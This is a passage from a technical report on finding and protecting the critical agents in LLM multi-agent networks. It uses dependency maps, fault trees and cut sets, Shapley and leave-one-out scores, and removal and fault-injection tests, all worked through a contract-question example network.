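If the coordinator stops 90% of errors, it can be more than three times as error-prone as each of four workers and still improve the network. If it stops only 23%, it has to be slightly more reliable than a worker. The experiments don't establish which percentage is realistic. The LangGraph result would suggest about 90% if 9.7% were the share of workers' errors that got through. The scaling study's 22.7% reduction in factual errors would suggest about 23%, but coordinators probably catch more than that, because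 the reduction already subtracts any errors they added.

The limits for ten workers are also harder to meet than they look, because a coordinator with ten workers has more work to divide and more results to read, which will probably raise its error rate.

Where a voter written in plain code is enough, it is usually safer than a coordinator, so a coordinator is more useful when the workers do different jobs.

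In the example network, C can cause errors when it assigns the work, but it can do little to prevent them. The extractors send their answers to V, so C never compares them. If a user asks when a lease ends and C tells the extractors to find when it begins, all three may return the same wrong date. V will pass it on, and the reviewers will catch the mistake only if they can see the user's original question. The designer could give the reviewers that question, or replace C with code that forwards the question unchanged.

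The operators of a real network would need to know p, q and d for the same tasks to decide whether a coordinator is worthwhile. None of these studies measures all three. Huang et al. and Xie et al. planted the faults themselves, so their results can't show how often faults occur naturally. The scaling study recorded natural errors but sorted them by type, not by the agent that made them.

The most useful new data would come from logs of successful and failed runs that record which agent made each error, whether the coordinator detected it and whether the final answer was still wrong. Researchers could then plant the same error in the coordinator and in each worker in turn, and compare the results with those from a network with the same budget but no coordinator. They would also need to measure crashes and wrong answers separately.

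## Can a dependency map find the critical agents?

An engineer can draw a dependency map from the design alone, before logging every agent's errors, which takes time, or planting faults, which requires a working network. The map is a graph of what each agent needs to work, including models, providers, data and tools. The engineer can use it to compute the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest groups of parts whose joint failure makes the network fail. A cut set with only one part is a single point of failure.

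### Drawing the map

1. Decide what counts as the network failing. For the example network, say it fails when the user doesn't get a correct answer.
2. List every agent and everything the agents share, such as providers, document stores, tools and logins.
3. Draw an arrow from each part to every part that needs it.
4. Where several arrows enter a part, mark whether it needs all of those inputs or whether any one suffices. Some parts fall in between, like a vote that needs two answers out of three.
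5. Compute the minimal cut sets.

Most of the arrows in a dependency map come from the system's design, but agents also do things the design doesn't specify. Execution records can supply some of the missing arrows. *GRADE* (2026) builds a dependency graph from a run's trace and can add logs of the files, databases and tools that the agents used. *DeFA* (2026) combines links that follow from the framework's conventions, such as the link between a tool request and its result, with links based on the meaning of the messages. *ASCon* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to read a trace and link two steps if one uses the other's output, works within a goal the other set, or responds to the other as feedback.

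These tools were built to trace a failure back to the step that caused it, so to find cut sets with them, the analyst has to merge each agent's steps into one node. Step 4 is harder, because a trace records that one agent used another's output but not whether it could have worked without it. In the example network, a normal run has three arrows into the voter V, one from each extractor, and the analyst has to read V's code to learn that two are enough. A standby that has never run won't appear in a trace.

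### From the map to the cut sets

Safety engineers compute cut sets with a fault tree, which has the network's failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. The marks on the dependency map are therefore reversed in the fault tree. A part that needs all its inputs gets an OR gate, because losing any one of them makes it fail. A part that can work with any one input gets an AND gate, because it fails only when all of them do.

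In the formulas below, each letter stands for the failure of that part, "+" means "or", and letters side by side mean "and". The coordinator C runs on provider Q, so the network loses it if C + Q. The same goes for the retrieval agent D. Extractors E1 and E2 both run on provider P, so the network loses both of them if

(E1 + P)(E2 + P) = E1E2 + E1P + E2P + P = E1E2 + P

The terms E1P and E2P drop out because P is enough by itself. Treating every part this way, and striking out each combination that contains a smaller one, leaves nine minimal cut sets:

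| Size | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| One part | C; D; V; P; Q |
| Two parts | E1 and E2; E1 and E3; E2 and E3; R1 and R2 |

The extractors and reviewers are redundant, since the network can lose any one of those five agents and keep working. But it still has five single points of failure, only two of which are agents.

P and Q are the easiest to miss, because having two providers looks like redundancy. The network needs both, since Q runs C and D while P runs two of the three extractors. If each provider is available 99.5% of the time, independently of the other, both are up 0.995², or 99.0%, of the time. The second provider therefore doubles the expected downtime, from about 44 hours a year with one provider to about 87. It might still be worth having for the sake of different models.

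*Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* explains the next step, which is to assign probabilities to the cut sets and rank them. If each agent fails 1% of the time, each provider 0.5%, and V's few lines of code 0.01%, all independently, the network fails about 3% of the time. C and D cause about two thirds of those failures, and P and Q cause nearly all the rest. The four pairs together add 0.04 percentage points, so better extractors would barely reduce the failure rate.

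The same cut sets apply whether a part stops or gives wrong output, because the user gets no correct answer either way. The reviewers R1 and R2 can block a bad answer but can't repair it. Releasing a wrong answer is often worse than releasing none, so it needs its own tree. A wrong answer gets out if something upstream goes wrong and at least one reviewer approves the result. If the reviewers can check the original question and the whole contract store, no single agent's mistake is enough. If they see only the documents that D fetched, a mistake by D is enough, because an outdated lease will look fine to both of them. A blind spot in P's model could also be enough.

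A part can therefore be critical in one tree but not in the other, and a single label of "critical" or "not critical" would hide that difference.

### Building the tree automatically

Working this out by hand is manageable with eight parts but not with eighty. A method called HiP-HOPS, short for Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies, automates much of it. Researchers have demonstrated it on a model of a twin-engine aircraft's fuel system, among other things. The engineer describes each component separately, stating how its output can go wrong because of its own faults or because of what it receives. For E1, the description might be:

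- No answer: E1 stops, P is down, or no documents arrive.
- Wrong answer: E1 misreads the documents, or the documents are wrong.

Software follows the connections back from the network's output and joins the components' descriptions into fault trees. If the designer replaces a component, only that component's description and connections need changing.

In the Hull experiment, Tunctürk and colleagues wrote failure logic of this kind by hand for their three replicas and voter. They evaluated it as a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, at both ends of each replica's estimated range of failure rates. Their logic differed from the real voter in two ways. They counted any two failed replicas as a failed vote, which was too pessimistic because the voter works through the hazard codes one at a time. If two replicas each omit a different code, each code still gets two votes and the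 answer is right. They also left out the fallback to two replicas, which made the model too optimistic. The researchers say a tool called HiP-HOPS-LLM can derive such logic from a LangGraph workflow, but they leave using it to future work.

### Why counting connections is not enough

Ranking agents by their number of connections would be much simpler, and network science gives some reason to try it. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks with a few highly connected hubs withstand random losses well but quickly break into disconnected parts when someone removes the hubs.

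The example network shows where this goes wrong. Suppose C sends instructions to D and each extractor, and each agent's link to its provider also counts.

| Part | Connections | Stops the network alone? |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, V | 5 each | Yes |
| E1, E2, E3 | 4 each | No |
| Q | 4 | Yes |
| P | 3 | Yes |
| R1, R2 | 2 each | No |

The count gets C, D and V right, but it puts P below all three extractors.

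Checking whether the network stays connected works even less well. According to Artime and colleagues, researchers most often measure damage by the size of the largest group of nodes still connected, although there is no general agreement on the right measure. In the example, removing any one of the five single points of failure leaves the other nine nodes connected in one group, which is the least damage possible by that measure. Artime and colleagues call connectedness a "bare-bones requirement" for a system to work.

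Dependence can also exist where there is no visible link. La (2017), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems*, notes that an overload in one part of a power grid can cause a failure in another part with no direct physical connection to it. In La's mathematical model, if two systems have similar average numbers of dependents per node, the one where those numbers vary more is less likely to suffer a widespread cascade from a random failure. A network with a few hubs might therefore get through many ordinary faults because they rarely hit a hub, so a good track record is only limited reassurance.

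Even this result depends on what each node needs. La cites earlier simulations of two interdependent networks in which more varied connections made random failures worse. In those simulations, a node also had to stay connected to the main body of its network to work. Step 4 of the procedure records this kind of rule, which counting connections leaves out.

Analysts sometimes take shortcuts to reduce computation, but finding the single points of failure in a network of 50 nodes takes only 50 checks, and finding the pairs of nodes that cause failure when removed together takes at most another 1,225. Artime and colleagues point out that testing every combination of removals in a network of that size means about 10¹⁵ cases.

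### Repairing the example

One repair, based on the cut sets, is to add a standby coordinator C2 and a standby retrieval agent D2, both on P, and a fourth extractor E4 on Q. If Q goes down, C2, D2, E1, E2 and R1 can still produce an answer, and if P goes down, C, D, E3, E4 and R2 can. With these additions, V is the only remaining cut set of one.

Provider outages now stop the network only when both providers are down at once, which would happen 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. With the failure rates assumed earlier, the network's overall failure rate drops from about 3% to about 0.09%. The number of minimal cut sets rises from nine to 19, but 14 of them are pairs and four are groups of three. A long list of cut sets is therefore not a bad sign if nearly all of them involve several simultaneous failures.

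V causes about a ninth of the remaining failures. If it were a language model that failed 1% of the time, it would cause more than nine tenths of them.

The repair protects less against wrong output than against crashes. *Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Parallel and Distributed Simulation* (D'Angelo, Ferretti and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard rule that surviving f crashes takes f + 1 copies, while outvoting f wrong copies takes 2f + 1 copies in total. In both cases, every copy must run on a different machine. Two coordinators can therefore survive one crash, but if they disagree, a vote cannot show which is right.

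Identical copies also share their bugs. D'Angelo and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had two guidance units running the same software. Both received the same correct input and crashed on the same data conversion, and the rocket lost its guidance. Similarly, running V on a second machine would protect against a hardware fault but not against a bug in V.

The fourth extractor makes ties possible. V passes on any answer that two extractors share, and E1 and E2 could now agree on one date while E3 and E4 agree on another, so the designer has to choose a rule for ties. Withholding the answer is probably best, because a misreading shared by E1 and E2 would then no longer win automatically, though the user would sometimes get no answer. When one provider is down, the two extractors on the other have to agree every time, so a single error by either one blocks the answer.

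### An older idea: copy the important agents

Researchers looked for the critical agents in a network long before language models, when "agents" were ordinary programs cooperating across many computers. Some systems had so many agents that copying them all would have taken too many computing resources. In *DARX* (2003), Marin, Bertier and Sens proposed copying each agent according to its importance at the time. For instance, an agent that collects the results matters far more near the end of a computation than at the start.

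They tested this on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which philosophers at a table compete for shared chopsticks. A thinking philosopher had no copy, because it could restart without loss to the others. A hungry one had a standby that regularly received its saved state. An eating one held chopsticks the others might be waiting for, so it had a copy that received every message. In groups of up to 50 philosophers, this scheme took only a little longer than having no copies. It also took much less time than copying every philosopher throughout, except in the smallest groups.

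The test measured the overhead of protection but not whether the protection worked, since the researchers discarded every run in which something failed. They also set the protection levels by hand. The service meant to observe the agents and inform those choices was not yet connected to the rest of DARX.

A later paper from the same line of research took on the estimation problem. Guessoum, Briot and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Multi-Agent Systems*, defined an agent's criticality as the potential impact of its failure on the whole organisation of agents. They estimated it in two ways. One used weights that a designer gave to roles, such as 0.7 for an agent that initiates a meeting and 0.4 for a participant. The other built a dependence graph from the number of messages between agents and updated it as the system ran. The number of copies of agent i was then

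nᵢ = r + wᵢR/W, rounded

where r is a minimum set by the designer, wᵢ is the agent's criticality, W is the total for all agents, and R is the number of copies the available machines can support. With one initiator, two participants, r = 1 and R = 15, the initiator gets eight copies and each participant five.

The formula sets sensible priorities but wastes copies. If copies crash independently 10% of the time, three copies will all be down only once in a thousand times, so an eighth adds almost no protection. Guessoum and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out where the copies run and what they cost, and they describe refinements that include how likely each copy is to fail.

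In the main test, 1,500 agents scheduled meetings while a simulator introduced 1,000 faults in ten minutes. A run failed if the simulator stopped a critical agent that had no copy. Both methods beat placing the copies at random, and the message-based method did best. That may be because a meeting's initiator writes to all the participants, so it can be identified by its high message count.

Message counts would be a poorer guide to the example network. R2's verdict may be a single word, and the providers don't exchange messages with each other or with the user. Guessoum and colleagues assumed that an agent doesn't depend on another if the two don't communicate. That may be reasonable for agents, but two agents that never communicate can still fail together if they share a provider. In *A Predictive Method for Providing Fault Tolerance in Multi-agent Systems*, de Luna Almeida, Aknine and colleagues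 instead estimated criticality from agents' plans, which at least allows agents to be protected before they start exchanging messages. DARX and the meeting scheduler dealt only with crashes.

### The 2026 agent dependency graph

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) revives the dependence graph for banks that run AI agents. The framework builds the graph from the inventory of models that banks already keep. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails a behavioural test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it, however many steps away. Each blocked agent also gets a severity score, which rises by 15 for every failed agent upstream and by 5 for every blocked one.

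The framework has a useful way of handling loops, which fault trees don't allow. If a reviewer can send work back to an extractor, each depends on the other. Narayanan and Nagaraj replace each agent in the loop with separate copies for each round, up to a fixed number of rounds, so that all the arrows point forwards in time.

The only test of the graph was a simulation with 17 invented agents and 15 arrows between them, and it ran no language model. When the agent that executes trades was made to fail its test, the system blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. This confirms that the code follows the rule, but the result was almost guaranteed because the rule defines which agents get blocked. The simulation provides no evidence on whether those six agents would have produced bad work.

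The rule can't represent a dependency that any one of several agents can satisfy. In the example network, it treats a failure of E1 as blocking V and both reviewers, even though the other two extractors could still carry the vote. It therefore counts every extractor as critical. The method can't separate real single points of failure from parts that have a working backup, though a bank may well prefer to stop too much rather than too little.

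The graph can also understate dependence because it only includes agents as nodes, even though the inventory records each agent's model and provider. In the simulated bank, four agents have nothing upstream, so they look independent. If all four used one model and that model failed, 16 of the 17 agents would fail or be blocked. Adding the model as a node would make this shared dependence obvious.

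### Where a map misleads

The worked example's table of parts omits the contract store, which is needed to answer every question. The store is a sixth single point of failure, which the repair does not address. The table also omits the mechanism that switches from C to C2. Logging file and database use, as *GRADE* can, would reveal the store, but such logs may contain sensitive data, and *GRADE* advises operators to keep them to a minimum and restrict access.

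Other dependencies don't show up in anything the operator can log. Suppose P and Q rent computers from the same cloud company, and faults there take both down 0.1% of the time. That is 40 times the 0.0025% calculated for the repaired network. The calculation was correct for the map, which had no node for the cloud company.

**Connections chosen at run time** are harder to handle because there may be no fixed map to draw. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) explains that in LangGraph, which it calls the most widely adopted framework of its kind, the graph limits which steps may run in parallel, but a model's output decides which conditional branch to take. Developers can also restructure the graph during a run. If C had that freedom, it might answer an easy question itself and skip the extractors, so no vote would take place. The paper proposes an alternative with fixed routing,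 which is less flexible but keeps the map accurate.

Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, let the set of agents that each agent consults change with the state of the system, so each state in effect has its own map. This is the right way to think about the problem, but the time needed to verify such a system grows exponentially. A practical compromise would be to draw one map from traces for each common type of request, and list the routes that the design permits but no trace contains.

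"Any one suffices" also holds only if the backup left running can handle all the work. In the repaired network, P normally serves three agents per question (E1, E2 and R1). When Q goes down, P also has to run C2 and D2, so its load rises by two thirds if each agent makes one call. If the operator's contract with P allows only four calls per question at busy times, the network can answer only 80% of its questions then, and retries would make the overload worse. Q's load doesn't rise when P goes down, so a test that switched off only P would miss the problem. The remedy is to write the required capacity next to each arrow and check it separately for each provider's failure.

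The most basic limit is that cut sets treat every part as either working or failed, while agents depend on how well other agents do their jobs. Reid and colleagues describe language models as having "spiky" abilities, excellent at one task and unexpectedly poor at another. C2 may be a good coordinator for leases but a bad one for loan agreements, and the map shows it only as a standby.

Suppose reviewers R1 and R2 independently catch 20% and 90% of wrong answers, and neither ever rejects a right one. Approval from either is enough, so the network blocks a wrong answer only when both catch it, which happens 18% of the time. If R1 stops, R2 decides alone and blocks 90%. Losing R1 makes the network much safer, yet the cut sets count R1 as a useful backup. An engineer could add these percentages to the map, but only after testing the reviewers on answers known to be wrong.

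## What do removal and fault tests find that a map misses?

A dependency map can list C2 as a standby for C, but only a test can show whether C2 does C's job well enough. The basic test is to interfere with one part of a running network, give the network tasks with known answers, and count how many more it gets wrong than before.

A removal test runs the network without one agent. A replacement test keeps that agent's role, prompt and tools but uses a different model. A corruption test leaves the agent running but makes its output wrong. The three tests can give very different results for the same agent. Removing D from the example network stops everything, but replacing D's model might change very little if D's output depends mostly on the search tool. Corrupting D's output can cause a silent failure, as with the old lease.

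### Two scores for an agent

The simplest score is leave-one-out, which is the success rate of the full network minus its success rate without the agent. The main alternative is the Shapley value, from game theory. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, records how much each adds when it joins, and averages this over every possible order. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, give the formula for agent i in a team of n:

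φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every team S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is that team's success rate. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose a network has a coordinator C and two identical workers, W1 and W2. It succeeds on 80% of tasks if it has C and at least one worker, and on none otherwise.

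| Order of joining | C adds | W1 adds | W2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, W1, W2 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| C, W2, W1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| W1, C, W2 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| W1, W2, C | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| W2, C, W1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| W2, W1, C | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | 53.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| **Leave-one-out** | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out is better than the Shapley value for finding a single point of failure. It shows that the network loses everything without C, while C's Shapley value is only 53.3 because it averages in teams that nobody would run. But leave-one-out gives each worker a score of zero, even though removing both would lose all 80 points. W1's Shapley value of 13.3 suggests this joint loss but doesn't establish it, since an agent that added 13.3 points to any team would have the same value. Measuring the joint loss requires a test that removes both workers together.

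### Removing an agent and replacing its model

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these tests on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting items in a game like Minecraft), WorkBench (office work with email, calendars and customer records), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of 100,000 documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). Each network had four or five specialised workers running on GPT-5.4. They arranged the workers in the four shapes from Kim and colleagues' scaling study: independent agents, a mesh, a star, and a star with links between the workers. They scored the agents on 100 tasks per benchmark and ran each configuration three times. In the replacement tests, they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

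In every network with a coordinator, removing it did more damage than removing any other agent, with Shapley values of −16 to −34 percentage points. Replacing its model changed success by only −4 to +3 points. One could predict the first result from a map, since a star network can't do much without an agent to assign the work, but not the second. The second result suggests that a standby coordinator running a different model would probably be good enough, at least on these tasks. It also fits the scaling study's finding that teams with weak coordinators did slightly better than teams with strong ones.

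By contrast, removing the Coder on LiveCodeBench, the only agent with permission to edit the program, lowered success by 62 points among independent agents and 64 in the mesh. Replacing its model also lowered success in all four shapes, so this network needed both the Coder role and a good model in it.

Lu and colleagues scored how evenly importance was spread across the agents, from 0 when only one agent matters to 1 when all matter equally.

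| Shape | PlanCraft, removal | PlanCraft, replacement | LiveCodeBench, removal | LiveCodeBench, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Mesh | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Star | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Star with worker links | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

In both kinds of star, importance was more concentrated under removal than under replacement on all four benchmarks. Results for the other shapes were less consistent. In the PlanCraft mesh, for instance, importance was more concentrated under replacement.

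The choice of substitute also affects the result. When Lu and colleagues tried a very small Llama model on PlanCraft, it took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. *Who's the MVP?* instead starts with a weak model in each of four modules of a single agent (planning, reasoning, action and reflection) and swaps in the model under test in all 16 combinations. Because a replacement score depends on both the model taken out and the one put in, an operator should test the model that would take over in an outage.

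Some agents made their network perform worse. On WorkBench, removing the least useful agent raised success by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%. Removing that agent left success the same or higher in 12 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and shape. A map would not show this, because an agent that hinders the others has the same arrows as one that helps.

The results also depend on what counts as success. Lu and colleagues tested MDTeamGPT, a network modelled on a meeting of hospital specialists, by replacing each agent's model and scoring both diagnosis and medical ethics. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by eight points but diagnostic accuracy by only one, a single answer on a test of 100 questions. An operator who measured only diagnosis would conclude that the safety reviewer hardly mattered. Replacing the specialist's model modestly lowered accuracy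 and raised the ethics score by six points.

### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Rerunning a network many times is expensive, so some researchers give a language model the record of a normal run and ask it what would have happened without a certain agent. For the full set of PlanCraft combinations, this cost $27, compared with $705 for actually removing the agents.

Prompting a model to predict whether a reduced team would succeed didn't work well. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most of the errors were predictions that the reduced team would succeed when it failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and more elaborate prompts didn't reliably help. In the two kinds of star network, with the elaborate prompts, the predicted average success rate was 43 to 47 percentage points too high, when the true average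 was 11% to 15%.

The predictions were more accurate where the answer was obvious. Among independent agents on LiveCodeBench, the judges mostly predicted correctly that a team without the Coder would fail, but an engineer could see that without a language model.

A model that overestimates how well a team copes without an agent could also easily mark a backup as sufficient on a map when it isn't. If a language model fills in those marks, someone should check them by switching the agent off.

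Leave-one-out is a safer way to save money. It used 2.2 to 3.3 times fewer tokens than Shapley values for removal tests, and up to 11.9 times fewer for replacement tests. When Lu and colleagues used each method to choose which agents to remove, replace or give better prompts, the success rates were almost identical.

### Duplicates that score zero

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values disagreed most on WorkBench, where two of the five workers had the same job, handling customer records and email with the same tools. Adding the second one brought no further gain. Removing almost any one agent from the full team made little difference, so most agents had leave-one-out scores near zero. Their Shapley values also counted what they contributed in smaller teams. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.50 among independent agents and only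 0.10 in the mesh.

A near-zero score could therefore mean that an agent is useless or that it has a good backup. An operator who deleted every agent with a near-zero score might delete both duplicates. No other worker had the customer-record or email tools, so without the duplicates, the network could not do any task that needed those tools.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example in which three agents each produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out scores all three at zero, while each has a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.7.

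The obvious remedy is to remove agents in pairs as well. The cost depends on how many combinations the operator tests:

| Test | Six agents | Runs for 100 tasks, three times each | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each agent | 6 | 1,800 | 20 |
| Remove each pair | 15 | 4,500 | 190 |
| Run every non-empty team | 63 | 18,900 | 1,048,575 |

(The tests in the first two rows also need a run of the full network for comparison, which the 63 teams already include.) With six agents, testing every single agent and every pair takes 21 configurations, a third of the full set, and would find every critical agent and every critical pair. With twenty agents, testing every team is infeasible, and even 190 pairs is a lot. But most pairs aren't worth testing, because the ones that matter are mostly agents that can substitute for each other. A map that includes tools would have identified the two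 WorkBench duplicates immediately.

### When another agent fills the gap

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a network that uses public data to answer questions such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. One agent clarifies the question, one finds a dataset, one writes code to analyse it, and one writes the report. The researchers removed each agent in turn, on 50 questions and with five different models, while the network's coordinator tried to cover for the missing one. A language model then compared each report with the full network's.

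Removing the agent that finds data or the one that analyses it often left the network unable to produce any meaningful report. Without the clarifying agent or the report writer, the network usually still produced a report, but a worse one. A map showing the four agents as a chain would make them all look equally necessary. The removal test showed that the coordinator could stand in, at least roughly, for the clarifying agent and the report writer, though nobody had designed it as their backup.

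How well the system could produce a report without its report writer depended on the model. Montazeri and colleagues have no results for Grok 3 Mini without that agent. They infer from the missing results that this model couldn't produce a report on its own. If they're right, the same agent is integral with one model and only helpful with another.

The paper reports 243 to 280 complete failures, which can't be a count of failed reports, because 50 questions and five models make only 250 reports per removal. It may be a count of the judge's comments. A more serious problem is that the judge tested factual consistency by checking whether a report contradicted itself or its own analysis, so a report based on the wrong dataset could pass. With GPT-4o Mini, the full network won only 42% of comparisons on this measure against the version with no analysis agent. A removal test can find silent failures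 only if the scoring compares the result with the truth.

The experiment also never removed the coordinator. Because the coordinator covered for all the other agents, its loss would probably have mattered most.

### Small contribution, large damage

Jiang and colleagues score agents from the record of a single run, without removing any agents. A language model picks out the parts of the final answer that earn points and traces each part to the agents whose work it rests on. If one agent found the key evidence and another drew the conclusion from it, each gets half the credit.

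To test whether these scores reveal which agents matter, the researchers removed one agent at a time or made it hallucinate at one of three strengths. They used four networks of five agents, with 50 cases each. The networks summarised meetings, worked out figures from tables, applied legal rules and answered medical questions. The average correlation between the agents' ranking by contribution and their ranking by damage was 0.61 for weak hallucinations, 0.87 for medium and strong ones, and 0.81 for removal.

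These are good results, but the networks made them easier to get. In all four, the last agent only passed the answer on unchanged, so it neither contributed nor did any damage, which gave every ranking one easy match. Without that agent, the average falls from 0.87 to 0.75 for medium hallucinations and from 0.7 to 0.4 for legal rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did every job, including playing the agents, grading the answers and tracing the contributions.

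Jiang and colleagues then built a network in which the last agent had real control over the answer. It merged the results of several specialists working in parallel and formatted the answer. This agent had a very low contribution score because it added no new content, yet when they corrupted it, the network's score collapsed. In a chain of five agents, corrupting almost any agent did serious damage, whatever its contribution.

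Contribution scores are therefore a poor way to find single points of failure. They are reasonable for identifying which agents did the useful work, but an agent that only copies, merges or formats, like the voter V in the example network, can ruin everything the others produce.

### Fault-injection tools

Fault injection means deliberately causing a crash, delay or wrong message and observing the effects. It is more precise than removing a whole agent because it can target a single message or tool call. Three projects show the current state of these tools for AI agents.

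Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe llmmas-otel, a tool that wraps around an existing network. It records each step, so an engineer can compare a normal run with a faulty one, and it can inject these faults:

| Where | Faults |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Delay or drop the message, or cut it short |
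| Tool calls | Delay, timeout, missing tool, malformed result |
| Calls to the model | Delay, timeout, rate limit, network error, malformed reply |

The researchers measured only the delays. They ran 30 programming tasks five times each, with a one-second pause in either the first planning call to the model or the message that handed over the plan. In a simple network with a planner and a coder, the two delays lengthened the run by an average of 1.1 and 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger network that designs, writes and tests software, they lengthened it by 48 and 59 seconds.

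Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay cascading through the network. That may be partly true, but a pause doesn't change the text the agents read, and the same task can run very differently each time anyway. The medians were only 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs dominate the averages. The paper doesn't report how much ChatDev's running time varies without a fault, so it's hard to know how much of the slowdown the pause caused.

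*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) measured whether tasks succeeded, but for single agents and with older models. It introduced faults into tool calls during jobs such as booking flights or closing support tickets. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits (refusals due to too many requests). Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but with 80 runs per fault, the best and worst results differ by only four runs.

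The tool also decides separately for each call whether to inject a fault. To reproduce a provider outage, a network test must make all calls to that provider fail at the same time.

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposes a broader framework for agent networks. Chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered, means causing failures on purpose in realistic conditions to see whether a system recovers. Owotogbe plans to simulate failed agents and disrupted communication and try the method with the consulting firm Deloitte, but the paper reports no experiments on agents.

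Most of the faults in these tools are easy to notice, such as an error code or a garbled reply. The stale-data fault in ReliabilityBench is an exception. It makes a tool return outdated information, much like D fetching last year's lease. Gupta includes it in the standard mix of faults but doesn't report its effect separately. This fault also changes only what a tool returns, so to test what happens when one agent sends another a plausible false statement, an engineer still has to write the message by hand or instruct an agent to make mistakes, as Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues did.

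### What the tests miss

A test can miss a shared cause of failure that it never triggers. Suppose an engineer removes E1, E2 and E3 from the example network one at a time. Each time, the other two can still win the vote, so all three look redundant. But these tests never stop provider P, which E1 and E2 share. A shared blind spot is even harder to find, because it appears only when a question triggers it.

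Rare inputs cause a similar problem. If D mishandles one lease in 100, a test with 100 randomly chosen leases has a 37% chance of including none that D mishandles. If D mishandles one in 1,000, the chance rises to 90%. Running the same 100 leases three times, as researchers often do to average out luck, doesn't help. The engineer has to look for unusual leases, such as ones with amendments or two end dates.

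Small losses are also hard to measure. When Lu and colleagues repeated their real removal tests on PlanCraft, the rankings of the different teams correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. That is enough to identify a coordinator whose loss makes the whole team fail, but not to tell whether the fourth most important agent matters more than the fifth.

And a test describes the network on the day someone ran it, so it misses later drift and any new model or prompt.

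### Using the map to choose the tests

A map and a set of tests miss different things, so it makes sense to use the map to decide what to test and the results to correct the map. For the example network, the engineer would list the eight original parts, the two providers and the contract store, then stop each one alone, which takes 11 tests. The map's cut sets add four pairs worth stopping together, three pairs of extractors and one pair of reviewers. That makes 15 tests, compared with 66 to stop every part alone and every pair together.

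The engineer should write down the expected result of each test before running it, because the unexpected results are the useful ones. If the network fails even though the map shows a working substitute, the substitute may be too weak, may lack some information, or may depend on something missing from the map. If the network survives a loss that the map shows as fatal, something is acting as an unofficial backup, as the coordinator did in PublicAgent. That backup and its dependencies belong on the map too.

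Testers should then run a second round in which the same parts keep running but produce wrong output. For D, this means fetching an old lease. A provider could serve a weaker model under the same name. Testers should count wrong answers that reach the user separately from missing ones. Any agent that can send emails or move money should work on copies of the real systems during these tests.

Running every test again after each small change would be impractical. A reasonable rule is to repeat the tests for the changed part and everything that depends on it, and to run the full set on a schedule to catch changes that nobody announced.

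None of these studies tested whether such results predict failures in a network that people use. Lu and colleagues tested their rankings on new tasks from the same benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues compared theirs with faults they had planted. Both checks are useful, but real faults may occur in other places and in combinations that nobody thought to plant.

In a proper trial, the operators of several networks would first name the parts they expect to be critical. They would then log every failure for some months, including those the network survived. Suppose the log contains 200 failures, 20 of them in parts on the critical list. If 18 of those 20 brought the network down and only 3 of the other 180 did, the list was a good guide. If the rates were about the same, it was useless. Without the harmless failures, nobody could tell these two cases apart, and an operator could seem to predict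 every outage by calling every part critical.

The trial should also compare the combined method with simpler ones, such as using the map alone, removing each agent once, or guessing that the coordinator is critical. If the guess does nearly as well, the extra work adds little. Someone would also have to check a random sample of finished answers against the source documents, because an ordinary log wouldn't show silent failures.

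## What happens when an integral agent fails, and can the network recover?

An operator who knows every critical agent still can't tell from that alone what users will see when one fails. The network may stop, as the example network does if D crashes and the extractors have nothing to read. It may continue at lower quality, for instance with two extractors instead of three. The failed agent's work may overload the remaining agents. Or the network may deliver wrong results without warning, as when D fetches an old lease.

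Recovery methods often replace one of these outcomes with another. For example, falling back to a weaker model can prevent a stop but cause a hidden loss of quality.

### When a message goes missing or arrives damaged

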